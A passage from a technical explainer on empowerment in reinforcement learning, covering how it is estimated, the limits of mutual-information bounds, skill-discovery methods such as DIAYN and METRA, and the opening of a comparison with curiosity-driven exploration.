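In the limit both actions have the same score, so step 4 no longer changes anything. The agent pushes less than half the time because every push adds noise, but it still has to push fairly often because the door never opens otherwise.

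Here, maximising gains only 0.011 bits over choosing actions uniformly. The gain is larger when many actions have the same effect, as in the corner of the 5 by 5 board. In an example from Jung and colleagues, 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same effect and the other has a different one, so a uniform choice conveys about 0.08 bits although the capacity is 1 bit. In another of their examples, an agent has two distinct options but many action sequences lead to a dead end. As the horizon grows from one step to five, the effective number of outcomes under a uniform choice falls from 2 to 1.14, while the maximum stays at 2.

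### Sampling continuous states

The angle of a robot's joint can take infinitely many values, so a program can't list every outcome. Jung and his co-authors replaced the sum in step 3 with a random sample. They assumed that each action sequence $a$ leads to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread of states, drew $M$ outcomes $s'_1,\dots,s'_M$ from it, and calculated

$$D(a)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log_2\frac{p(s'_j\mid s,a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'_j\mid s,b)}.$$

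The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. It still lists every action sequence and compares each one with all the others, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, three steps and 200 samples per sequence, one round takes about 3 million evaluations. With ten steps it would take about $2\times10^{16}$.

Continuous states also create a problem in simulations without noise. Two slightly different pushes on a pendulum, for example, almost always lead to slightly different angles, so every action has a distinct outcome and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and his colleagues therefore added artificial noise. With too little noise, all states still scored close to the maximum, and with too much, the effects of different actions became impossible to tell apart. The right amount depended on the horizon and the length of a time step, and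 they had to find it by trial and error for each problem.

They first tested agents on three simulated systems whose dynamics they knew. At each moment, the agent chose the action that led to the next state with the highest empowerment:

- The pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it directly. The agent swung it back and forth to build up speed, then balanced it upright. Its behaviour was nearly the same as the optimal solution for an explicit reward.
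- The bicycle stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. One surprising failure came from sampling error and disappeared when the researchers drew more samples.
- The acrobot, a two-part gymnast on a bar with a motor only at the hips, swung up into a handstand and held it.

The acrobot result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the agent's three actions was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand position. The agent found its own way up and worked out when to use the controller, but it didn't discover how to balance. All three experiments also test whether the agent can keep a system "alive", which favours empowerment.

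In a further pendulum experiment, the agent had to learn the dynamics as it went. It used Gaussian process regression, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. To predict several steps ahead, it fed the average prediction for each step into the next and ignored the accumulated uncertainty. This makes the model overconfident, though the researchers considered the error negligible over the few steps they used.

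### Recovering the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende found a way to avoid listing the sequences. They used the fact that mutual information is symmetric. The calculations above measure how much the action reveals about the outcome, but one can equally measure how much the outcome reveals about the action:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s).$$

Here $A$ can be a whole sequence of actions. The first term is fairly easy because the program itself sets the distribution of actions, $\omega(a\mid s)$. The second term is

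$$H(A\mid S',s)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a\mid s',s)\big],$$

where $p(a\mid s',s)$ is the probability that the agent took the actions $a$, given that it ended up in $s'$. Calculating this probability is hard, since it depends on every other sequence that could also have led to $s'$.

The researchers replaced it with an approximation $q(a\mid s',s)$, known as a decoder. This is a neural network that receives the starting state and the final state and predicts the actions in between. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is never negative:

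$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\log p(a\mid s',s)-\log q(a\mid s',s)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

On average, then, $\log q$ cannot exceed $\log p$. Substituting $q$ for $p$ in the mutual information can only lower the result:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\ \ge\ H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid s',s)\big].$$

David Barber and Felix Agakov introduced this variational lower bound in 2003. The difference between its two sides is the average divergence between $p$ and $q$, so the bound is exact when the decoder $q$ equals $p$.

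For the agent that pushes the stiff door half the time, a perfect decoder predicts a push with certainty if the door is open and with probability 1/3 if it is shut. The bound then equals the true value of 0.311 bits. A worse decoder that predicts even odds only when the door is shut gives a bound of $1-0.75=0.25$ bits. One that always predicts even odds gives a bound of zero, although the agent's control over the door is the same in all three cases.

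The bound is practical because the program never has to calculate the probability of an outcome. The agent acts, the program records where it ends up, and the decoder learns to predict the actions from these records by supervised learning. It predicts them one at a time, each from the one before, so the computation this step needs grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially.

Improving the decoder tightens the bound, but finding the capacity also requires the best distribution of actions. For a fixed decoder, this is

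$$\omega^*(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log q(a\mid s',s)\big]\Big).$$

This formula makes actions more likely if the decoder can identify them from their results. Mohamed and Rezende show that, with a perfect decoder, it reduces to step 4 of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Their method therefore approximates that algorithm by alternately improving $q$ and $\omega$. They also had to choose a limit on the entropy of the actions, because the maximisation could otherwise diverge. They trained another network to output the empowerment estimate directly.

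The method's estimates of empowerment closely matched the exact values in grid environments of up to 400 states, using a five-step horizon and images of 20 by 20 pixels. Both sets of values peaked in the middle of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors of a two-room environment. In the two-room environment, the correlation between them was 1.00 and $R^2$ was 0.90. The lower $R^2$ suggests that the estimates had the right pattern but were somewhat off in size, which matters little to an agent that only needs to know which state is better.

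The researchers then moved to environments too large for the exact method. In one with a locked door and a key, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent blocked a corridor with a wall to protect itself. In a physics simulation with a predator, it learned to escape. These experiments showed that the approach could be used in larger environments, but there were no exact values to check the results against.

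Most early methods count only the final state as the outcome. *The Journey is the Reward* (Binas, Ozair and Bengio, 2019) instead trained a decoder on everything the agent had seen along the way. The agent could push each of the 81 pixels in an image in one of four directions or leave it alone, which gives $5^{81}$ possible actions at every step. It received one of 256 codes and had to move three patches so that the decoder could identify the code. It succeeded in a median of 9 steps, compared with 179 for the baseline. Sometimes the patches reached the same arrangement by different routes, and a decoder given only the final image could not have distinguished those routes.

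### Gradients through a model

Mohamed and Rezende's main method learned from the agent's experience without a model of the environment, so it could not calculate directly how a small change in an action would change the outcome. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, used a differentiable model, meaning one that supplies exactly this information. If they didn't know the system's equations, they trained a neural network on recorded observations and actions. They could then draw $N$ actions $a_i$ from $\omega$, use the model to predict the outcomes $s'_i$, and adjust $\omega$ and $q$ together to increase

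$$\hat I(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log q(a_i\mid s'_i,s)-\log\omega(a_i\mid s)\big].$$

This is the same lower bound as before, estimated from samples. The second term is the entropy of the actions. The first term now constrains it, so the entropy limit is no longer necessary.

Karl and colleagues also estimated empowerment over one step instead of $n$, and trained a separate policy to maximise its total over many steps. The decoder therefore had to recover only one action, however far ahead the policy planned. This total differs from $n$-step empowerment, but the two gave similar results when they tested both on a ball in a box (ten steps) and a pendulum (five steps).

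The policy swung the pendulum up and moved the ball away from the walls, which absorb any push into them. Four balls, each with 40 laser range sensors, moved towards one another while avoiding collisions, because each ball's actions changed its own laser readings more when the others were close. On a simulated two-legged robot with 24 measurements, the policy learned to balance but not to walk. The robot's standard reward includes hand-written penalties for falling over, which empowerment made unnecessary.

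The method's weak point is its model, because wrong predictions can produce a precise gradient towards control the agent doesn't have. The method also has to train an action distribution, a decoder and a policy together, and it needs a regularisation setting that ranged from 5 to 2,000 during the pendulum experiment alone.

### A channel with a direct solution

Some channels have a capacity that a program can calculate without a decoder. One is the linear Gaussian channel, in which the outcome is a matrix times the action, plus random noise:

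$$S'=G(s)\,A+\eta.$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions written as a list of numbers, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and $G(s)$ describes how strongly each action affects each part of the outcome. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this channel into $k$ independent lines with strengths $g_i(s)$. If $P$ is the agent's total "power", a limit on the size of its actions, then the capacity is

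$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p_i\ge0,\ \sum_i p_i\le P}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2\big(1+g_i(s)\,p_i\big).$$

The best division of the power is $p_i=\max(1/\nu-1/g_i,\,0)$. A simple search finds the number $\nu$ that makes the shares add up to $P$. For example, with two lines of strengths 4 and 1 and a total power of 1, the best division puts 0.875 on the strong line and 0.125 on the weak one, for a capacity of 1.17 bits. An equal split would give 1.08 bits.

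In a 2013 paper separate from their survey, Salge and his co-authors applied this formula to systems whose equations they knew. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues learned $G(s)$ from experience instead. Few real systems are linear, so they also trained networks to translate observations and action sequences into sets of numbers, called latent representations, for which the linear formula would hold. Training required the latent representations to retain enough information to reconstruct the original inputs, and $G(s)$ times the latent actions to predict the latent outcome.

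The researchers compared their method with the two earlier ones. All three kept a ball near the centre of a box, but only the new method consistently balanced a pendulum. Karl and colleagues had reported that their policy swung up a pendulum reliably, so the result may depend on the set-up. The new method's estimates also varied less in relative terms over ten runs with different random seeds. It worked from 64 by 64 pixel images of the pendulum, where Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high score. It also kept a one-legged hopping robot standing for 200 steps, using a 64-step horizon, which is too long for any method that lists action sequences.

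Zhao and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased, but this holds only if the channel has the assumed form. The stiff door doesn't fit that form, because only pushing it adds noise, whereas the noise term $\eta$ is the same for every action. The number of bits also depends on the power limit, the noise level and the scale of the latent representation, none of which is set by the environment alone. The score is therefore better for ranking states than for measuring an agent's control in absolute terms.

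### Errors in the estimates

A loose lower bound can rank states in the wrong order, because a decoder is usually better in some states than in others. The order would stay the same if the bound were equally loose everywhere. Suppose the stiff door has a capacity of 0.322 bits, but a poor decoder gives a bound of 0.25. Another state has a capacity of 0.28 bits and a perfect decoder, so its bound is also 0.28. The agent would learn to prefer the second state, where it has less control but its actions are easier for the network to recognise.

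Contrastive estimators avoid the need for a full decoder, which is hard to build when there is a lot to predict. They take $K$ pairs of actions and outcomes, and a network $f$ learns to give each outcome a high score with the action that produced it and a low score with the others:

$$I(A;S')\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{e^{f(a_i,s'_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(a_j,s'_i)}}\right].$$

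The numerator is also one of the $K$ terms in the sum in the denominator, so the fraction cannot exceed $K$. The estimate therefore cannot exceed $\log_2 K$, however much control the agent has. With 256 pairs, the limit is 8 bits. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), a physics paper that uses the same estimator, gives a short proof of this limit.

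Estimates can become inaccurate well before they reach the limit. On the 5 by 5 board with a four-step horizon, the centre has 4.64 bits of empowerment and a corner has 3.91, a difference of 0.74 bits before rounding. Even with a perfect network, a contrastive estimator using 16 pairs would on average give 3.46 bits for the centre and 3.16 for the corner. The centre still ranks higher, but the difference shrinks to 0.30 bits, so random errors could more easily reverse the order.

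Other estimators have no such limit but fluctuate more. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that when mutual information was large, the existing lower bounds had either high bias or high variance. They proposed a family of estimators that trades bias against variance through a setting $\alpha$, which raises the limit to $\log_2(K/\alpha)$.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a small sample without assumptions about the underlying distribution. This is because rare events can greatly change the true mutual information but may be missing from the sample. An event with a probability of one in $N$ has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure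 for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information.

This isn't a serious problem for small grids, since 8 bits corresponds to only 256 samples. But 30 bits corresponds to about a billion, and a robot with many joints could plausibly have that much control over a long horizon. These numbers are for one starting state, although a network can share what it learns between similar states. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) cites the exponential requirement as a problem for estimating empowerment from images. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and using the difference between two estimated entropies, which did better than existing lower bounds in their synthetic experiments.

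All of these limits apply even when an agent has plenty of relevant data, but during pre-training it usually has data only from places it has visited. If an agent has explored only one of two identical rooms, its decoder may do little better than chance in the other, which would make the agent's estimated control there close to zero. The agent then has no reason to enter that room and collect the data that would correct the mistake. A learned model of the dynamics can also make the opposite error and predict control that doesn't exist, but the agent will discover this when it gets there.

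Jung and his colleagues dealt with unfamiliar states by being optimistic about them. If $u$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, scaled from 0 to 1, and $N_n$ is the number of action sequences, the agent used the score

$$\tilde{\mathcal{E}}=\hat{\mathcal{E}}+u\,\big(\log_2 N_n-\hat{\mathcal{E}}\big).$$

A completely unfamiliar state gets the highest possible empowerment, and this bonus disappears as the model improves. The bonus gives the agent a reason to explore, but it means that part of the reward comes from uncertainty rather than empowerment. The method also needs a reliable measure of uncertainty, which Gaussian processes provide and ordinary neural networks often don't.

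Finally, the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. In the pendulum experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the map of empowerment took about 200,000 steps to settle, and the policy took another 800,000. The policy would have had to unlearn some of what it learned in the first phase. Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating all the empowerment values in advance. Methods that estimate empowerment from an agent's skills can't avoid it, since the skills keep changing during training.

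## How is it related to unsupervised skill discovery?

Unsupervised skill discovery also trains an agent before it has a task, and its usual objective is effective empowerment. The agent receives a code at the start of each attempt and learns to behave differently enough under each code that an observer could tell which one it received. Most methods begin every attempt in the same state or in a narrow range of states, so the agent learns what it can do from there but not whether another state would be a better starting point.

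Suppose an agent always starts in a corner of the 5 by 5 board and has a four-step horizon. It can reach 15 cells, so skill discovery with 15 codes would ideally teach it 15 behaviours, one ending in each cell. Empowerment pre-training would teach it only to walk to the centre. One of the 15 skills also ends in the centre, but skill discovery doesn't identify that skill as better than the other 14.

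*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al.) states that skill learning is not the same as empowerment. Skill learning is half of the empowerment calculation, because any set of skills gives a lower bound on a state's potential empowerment. The paper's algorithm, SEE, uses this bound to score states and trains a second policy to seek out high-scoring states. Most research on skills leaves out the second policy and uses the skills themselves once a task is given.

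### From VIC to DIAYN

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, introduced a method (VIC) for learning options, which are skills with a rule for when to stop. A network $q$, known as a discriminator, tries to guess the code $z$ from the first state $s_0$ and the final state $s_f$. If $p(z\mid s_0)$ is the probability of drawing that code, the agent's reward at the end of an attempt is

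$$r=\log_2 q(z\mid s_0,s_f)-\log_2 p(z\mid s_0).$$

On average, this is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the final state, for the same reason as Mohamed and Rezende's bound for action sequences. The researchers also compared closed-loop with open-loop control in a noisy 25-by-25 grid of four rooms. In 25 steps, a closed-loop agent could reliably bring about 45.9 different outcomes, compared with only 4.7 for an open-loop agent.

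The average reward from a state also estimates its empowerment, and Gregor and colleagues suggested that agents could use these estimates to find states with high empowerment. They added that an agent should look for states where it expects to have the most control after learning, because an ability it can't learn to use doesn't help it.

VIC was difficult to train with neural networks because the reward came from a discriminator that was still learning. The researchers had more success with a version without codes, in which a network inferred the agent's actions from its final observation. In a 6 by 6 grid with three pushable blocks, an agent trained this way could reach about 1,200 distinguishable states. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that the reward in the version without codes is biased in environments with randomness, so the agent can settle on an inferior set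 of behaviours. The paper corrected the bias by adding a model of the environment.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) kept the codes but changed the objective. Its method, DIAYN, gives every code the same fixed probability and shows the discriminator every state the agent visits instead of only the last. It also rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while the discriminator can still identify its code.

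The fixed probabilities solve a problem in VIC, which drew codes more often if they had earned high rewards. Those codes then got more practice and improved further, until the agent used only a handful. Fixing the probabilities need not reduce the information. The agent at the stiff door, which does best by pushing 40% of the time, can do so with ten equally likely codes if four make it push and six make it wait.

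DIAYN's reward follows from the definition of mutual information between the code $Z$ and the visited states $S$:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)\big].$$

DIAYN substitutes the discriminator's guess, $q(z\mid s)$, for $p(z\mid s)$, which again gives a lower bound:

$$I(S;Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the codes and the states that the agent visits under each of them. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore raise it if the agent receives the quantity in brackets as its reward in every state:

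$$r_z(s)=\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z).$$

With eight equally likely codes, $-\log_2 p(z)$ is 3 bits. The agent's reward is 3 bits if the discriminator is certain of the right code, 2 bits if it gives that code a probability of one half, and zero if it gives all eight codes equal probability. The term $\log_2 p(z)$ is constant, but without it every reward would be zero or negative, so the agent would do best by ending each attempt as quickly as possible.

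Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward. On several standard benchmarks, one of the skills happened to solve the task. A four-legged robot, the Ant, learned to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line.

### Eight skills, three bits

Eight codes contain $\log_2 8=3$ bits, so an agent's behaviour can convey at most 3 bits about which code it received. On an unbounded board, the agent can reach 13 cells within two steps, so its eight skills can each end in a different cell, and the discriminator can then identify them perfectly. Eight skills that walk 100 steps in different directions would convey the same 3 bits, so once the skills are perfectly distinguishable, going further doesn't increase the mutual information.

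Going further can even lower the reward during training. If the discriminator can only guess in an unfamiliar state, the agent's reward there falls from 3 bits to zero. Gregor and colleagues noticed this problem in VIC, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes it as actively discouraging exploration. In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) found that existing methods of this kind tended to cover the state space poorly.

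DIAYN's reward for random actions partly counters this, because skills with more random actions must be farther apart to stay recognisable. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway and learned skills that left it and spread out in the room beyond. But the skills still move apart only as far as the discriminator needs to distinguish them.

Adding skill codes raises the limit on mutual information slowly, since a limit of 10 bits requires 1,024 codes. Continuous codes remove the limit, but mutual information still doesn't measure distance. In a noiseless simulation, final positions a millimetre apart can identify a skill as well as positions a kilometre apart.

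The limit is just as serious when the skills are used to measure empowerment. On the 5 by 5 board with a four-step horizon, eight skills would give both the centre and a corner a score of 3 bits, so an agent relying on these scores would have no reason to leave the corner.

### Rewarding distance

Two later methods changed what the agent's network predicts. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) describes both as variants of mutual information skill learning (MISL).

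DADS, from 2020, reverses the direction of prediction. Its network predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state and the code, and the agent's reward is

$$r=\log_2 q(s'\mid s,z)-\log_2 p(s'\mid s),$$

where $p(s'\mid s)$ is the prediction without the code. The agent does well if its next state is easy to predict for someone who knows the skill and hard for someone who doesn't. A planner can then use the network to string skills together, because it has learned what each skill does. With eight codes, however, the average reward still can't exceed 3 bits per step, and predicting the next state is expensive if the state is an image.

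Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), from 2022, moves further from mutual information. A contrastive network learns to match transitions (pairs of consecutive states) with codes. The agent tries to make its transitions as varied as possible, as measured in the representation this network learned. This rewards coverage directly, so CIC is partly an exploration method.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, gave the objective a sense of distance. Mutual information compares the true combinations of states and codes, $p(s,z)$, with the combinations one would see if they were unrelated, $p(s)p(z)$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. METRA replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other:

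$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z)=\mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\,p(s)p(z)\big).$$

This requires a way to measure how far apart two states are. The researchers used temporal distance, the smallest number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to the other. Comparing pixels would not work, because two images of the same room can differ in almost every pixel.

METRA learns a map $\phi$ that assigns each state a position in a space with few dimensions, and the code $z$ is a direction in that space. The agent's reward for one step is its progress in that direction:

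$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z,\qquad \|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le 1.$$

The constraint limits each step to at most one unit in the map, so the map can't simply be stretched to produce larger rewards. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate positions cancel, and the total reward is $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^{\top}z$. On the unbounded board, with a map that preserves distances along a row, an agent told to go east receives 2 for walking two cells and 100 for walking a hundred. Under DIAYN, it could receive the same 3 bits per step on both walks once the skills were distinguishable.

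The map has few dimensions, so it can't represent everything. A robot can change the pose of its legs in a few time steps, but it may need hundreds to cross a room. Position therefore takes up most of the map, and the robot learns to travel in different directions rather than to hold different leg poses.

The METRA paper compares its method with 11 earlier ones in five simulated environments. METRA was the only one that learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from camera images alone, although the floor's colours revealed the robot's location. In most of the environments, its skills covered more ground than those of the other skill-discovery methods.

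METRA's map of states cannot show that a journey takes longer in one direction than in the other. If a robot can jump down from a ledge in two steps but needs 50 to climb back, the map can place the two states at most two units apart. The researchers consider this harmless in their test environments, where most movements are easy to reverse, but it would matter in environments where movements are hard to reverse.

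### Is METRA still mutual information?

Zheng et al. argued that METRA's success did not require abandoning mutual information. They first pointed out that, in METRA's theory, no single step may cover more than one unit of the map. The code enforces this only on average, by penalising the mean squared length of a step. After training METRA on the Ant for 20 million steps, they found a mean squared length of 0.988, close to the limit of 1, but individual steps varied widely in length.

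They then compared this penalty with a standard contrastive lower bound. Writing $\Delta$ for $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, the bound on the mutual information between transitions and codes is

$$I(S,S';Z)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\Delta^{\top}z'}\big]\Big].$$

This bound uses natural logarithms. Its first term is large when each step goes in the direction of the agent's code. The second term penalises steps that also match randomly chosen codes $z'$. If the codes are spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions, the penalty for a short step is approximately $\|\Delta\|^2/(2d)$, which is again proportional to the squared length. METRA therefore learns its map by approximately maximising a bound on mutual information. When the researchers replaced METRA's objective with the contrastive bound, the Ant explored just as well.

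However, METRA's agent receives only the first term as its reward. Zheng and colleagues interpret the missing penalty as an exploration bonus. When they restored the penalty so that the agent maximised the full bound, the agent failed to discover useful skills. Mutual information can therefore explain how METRA learns its representation but not, on its own, why the agent explores so widely.

The researchers derived a new method, contrastive successor features (CSF), which learns the map from the contrastive bound and keeps METRA's reward. CSF predicts the agent's total future movement on the map instead of its total future reward. Multiplying this prediction by a skill's code gives the value of that skill. In tests on six tasks with ten random seeds each, CSF covered about as much ground as METRA on four tasks, much more on a robot-arm task and less on the four-legged robot that sees through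 a camera.

METRA and CSF are both sensitive to the number of dimensions in the code. CSF also depends on the exact form of the score $\Delta^{\top}z$, and it performed very badly with the alternatives that the researchers tried. Neither method learned reliably in a game with five connected rooms, discrete actions, random layouts and a limited view.

| Method | What it maximises | Incentive to go further |
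|---|---|---|
| VIC | $I(Z;S_f\mid s_0)$ | Only until skills are distinguishable |
| DIAYN | $I(Z;S)$, plus a reward for random actions | Slightly more, since random skills need more space |
| DADS | $I(Z;S'\mid S)$ | Only until skills are distinguishable |
| CIC | Variety of transitions | Yes, wherever it increases variety |
| METRA | Wasserstein dependency between $S$ and $Z$ | Yes, in proportion to the steps needed |
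| CSF | Map: a bound on $I(Z;S,S')$. Policy: that bound without its penalty | Yes, as in METRA |

### Skills as goals

In *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), Andrew Levy and his co-authors give the agent a reason to travel further while keeping mutual information as the objective. The code is a goal, such as a position to reach, and the agent's score depends on how close it gets. Early in training, DIAYN's skills all visit the same few states, so the discriminator can hardly tell them apart and gives the agent little guidance. A goal gives clear guidance from the start because moving closer always raises the score.

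Goals usually have the disadvantage that a designer must decide which ones to set. *Hierarchical Empowerment* instead learns the range of goals by maximising

$$H(Z\mid s_0)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathcal N(z;\,s_n,\sigma_0)\big].$$

The entropy term favours a larger range of goals, while the second term penalises goals far from the state where the agent ends up, $s_n$. Because the tolerance $\sigma_0$ is fixed, the objective now depends on distance. If the goals fill a rectangle and the agent learns to reach twice as far in both dimensions, the entropy rises by 2 bits. Training alternates between practising goals in and around the current rectangle and adjusting the rectangle to match what the agent can do.

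To travel long distances, the method stacks several policies in levels. Each higher level's actions are goals for the level below, so if every level made ten decisions, four levels could plan over 10,000 steps. In a navigation task with a simulated ant, agents with four levels learned skills that covered an area more than a hundred times larger than in earlier work.

This approach needs a model of the environment's dynamics. It also assumes that the reachable goals form a simple region in which all are equally likely, which would not describe a maze well. Accurate models are hard to learn when observations are complex and random, so *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) presents an algorithm for measuring empowerment without a simulator.

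Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, used a tighter bound on mutual information to learn skills together with a compressed version of the agent's observations. They argue on theoretical grounds that maximising empowerment favours representations that are sufficient statistics, meaning that the compression loses no relevant information.

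*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) gives another reason to expect useful representations. If two states differ only in which button does what, an agent that learns skills by maximising mutual information will use each skill to press whichever button produces the same result in both states, so the skill represents the result regardless of the controls.

### When the starting point changes

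Skills learned from one starting point may not work from another. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used METRA to train a robot that always started at position (0,0). When they moved the starting point, the same skill code produced different paths. The policy had learned to rely on the robot's absolute position, which should not affect how it walks forward.

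The GenDa method gives the policy a restricted view of the state. METRA's map already captures the robot's position, so GenDa trains a second representation to retain what the map leaves out, such as the robot's pose. The policy sees only this second representation and the skill code, which encourages the robot to walk the same way wherever it is.

GenDa also makes better use of old experience. Skill-discovery methods store past attempts together with their codes and learn from them repeatedly. But the map keeps changing during training, so a code that meant "go north" at the time may now mean "go east", and the old label teaches the agent the wrong lesson. GenDa replaces the label with the direction that the agent actually travelled on the current map:

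$$z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\|\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\|}.$$

On its own, this could make the problem too easy, because the map could shrink until every journey seemed to go in the same direction. The researchers therefore added a term that keeps the directions spread out. In tests with four random seeds, GenDa covered more ground or completed more tasks than METRA, CSF, DIAYN and CIC in every environment. It also learned meaningful skills for a simulated dog and a simulated fish, where the other methods failed.

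An agent pre-trained to maximise empowerment could use GenDa's skills to act once it has reached an empowered state, because those skills work everywhere. But GenDa doesn't provide a way to choose which state to reach.

### Using skills once a task arrives

The simplest way to use a set of skills is to try each one and keep whichever gets the highest task reward. With 50 skills this takes at least 50 attempts. METRA and CSF can skip the search if the task is to reach a known state $g$, because the map gives the direction from the current state $s$:

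$$z=\frac{\phi(g)-\phi(s)}{\|\phi(g)-\phi(s)\|}.$$

METRA did better in this way than three earlier methods on all five goal-reaching tasks in its evaluation, without any further training.

If no skill is good enough, designers can fine-tune the best one. Eysenbach and colleagues did this for three simulated robots, and each learned its task faster than a robot that started from scratch. They left the pre-training steps out of the comparison, assuming either that a robot can practise without a reward for as long as it needs or that many tasks will reuse the same pre-training. Neither assumption would hold for a designer with only one task and an expensive robot.

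For longer tasks, designers can train a controller that chooses a skill, lets it run for a fixed number of steps and then chooses again. In CSF's tests, the controller chose every 25 steps in attempts of 200 steps, so it made eight decisions instead of 200. Making fewer decisions helps most when rewards are rare. Random actions would open the door that takes ten correct moves about once in ten million attempts. If an agent had eight skills and could get through the door by using two of them in the right order, a controller choosing skills at random would succeed about once in 64 attempts.

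Eysenbach and his co-authors tested such a controller on a robot that had to visit five points in a fixed order, with a reward only at each point, and on another that had to jump over hurdles. In both tasks it outperformed standard algorithms without skills. But designers often freeze the skills while the controller learns, so the agent can't do anything that its skills don't already contain, such as opening the door if none of them goes near it.

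A skill set gives designers several ways to begin a task, whereas an empowerment-seeking policy gives them only one. The disadvantage of a skill set is having to find the right skill, which becomes harder as the set grows.

### Learning skills during the task

Skills may not need a separate training phase. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns its options and its task at the same time, from a single stream of experience. At each decision, it can choose a basic action or an option that runs for several steps.

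Wayfarer derives its options from a Laplacian representation rather than by maximising mutual information. This representation is a set of features that change as slowly as possible while the agent moves. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, for example, the slowest useful feature would be low in one room and high in the other. For each feature, Wayfarer learns one option that raises it and another that lowers it. In this world, those two options would take the agent through the door in opposite directions.

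A countdown timer also changes slowly, but the agent can't affect it. Wayfarer avoids building options around features like this by requiring its representation to help predict which actions the agent took. Like an empowerment agent with a suitable sensor, it concentrates on the parts of the world it can control.

The task reward determines when Wayfarer uses an option. The agent seems to favour options at the edge of familiar territory and to switch to basic actions as it learns an area. On ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, it achieved the best results so far among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, using the same settings for every game. The largest gains came in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

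These results weaken the case for learning skills in advance when only one task matters. Wayfarer can concentrate on options that help with its game, while DIAYN values a backflip and a fall equally until someone supplies a reward. Pre-training has the advantage if designers don't yet know the task, or if many tasks will share the same skills. However, Lintunen and Machado find that options learned in one part of a game work in parts the agent has not seen, so some reuse of skills is possible without a separate pre-training phase.

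## How does it differ from curiosity, and which prepares an agent better?

Skill discovery and empowerment both reward an agent for control. Most other pre-training methods, known as curiosity and exploration methods, reward it for learning something new or for going somewhere it has rarely been. These methods have done better than control-based ones in the largest comparisons so far, although those comparisons have tested empowerment only over very short time horizons.

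### Error, disagreement and rarity

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict the next state, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake:

$$r=\|f(s,a)-s'\|^2.$$

Once the model has learned to predict what an action does, the curiosity reward disappears and the agent has a reason to try something else. A well-known variant, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), measures prediction error in a compressed version of the state. It learns this compression by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive states, so the compression tends to leave out things the agent can't affect.

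Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction of the future with an arbitrary puzzle. A network $\hat f$ with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the list. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r=\|f_\theta(s')-\hat f(s')\|^2.$$

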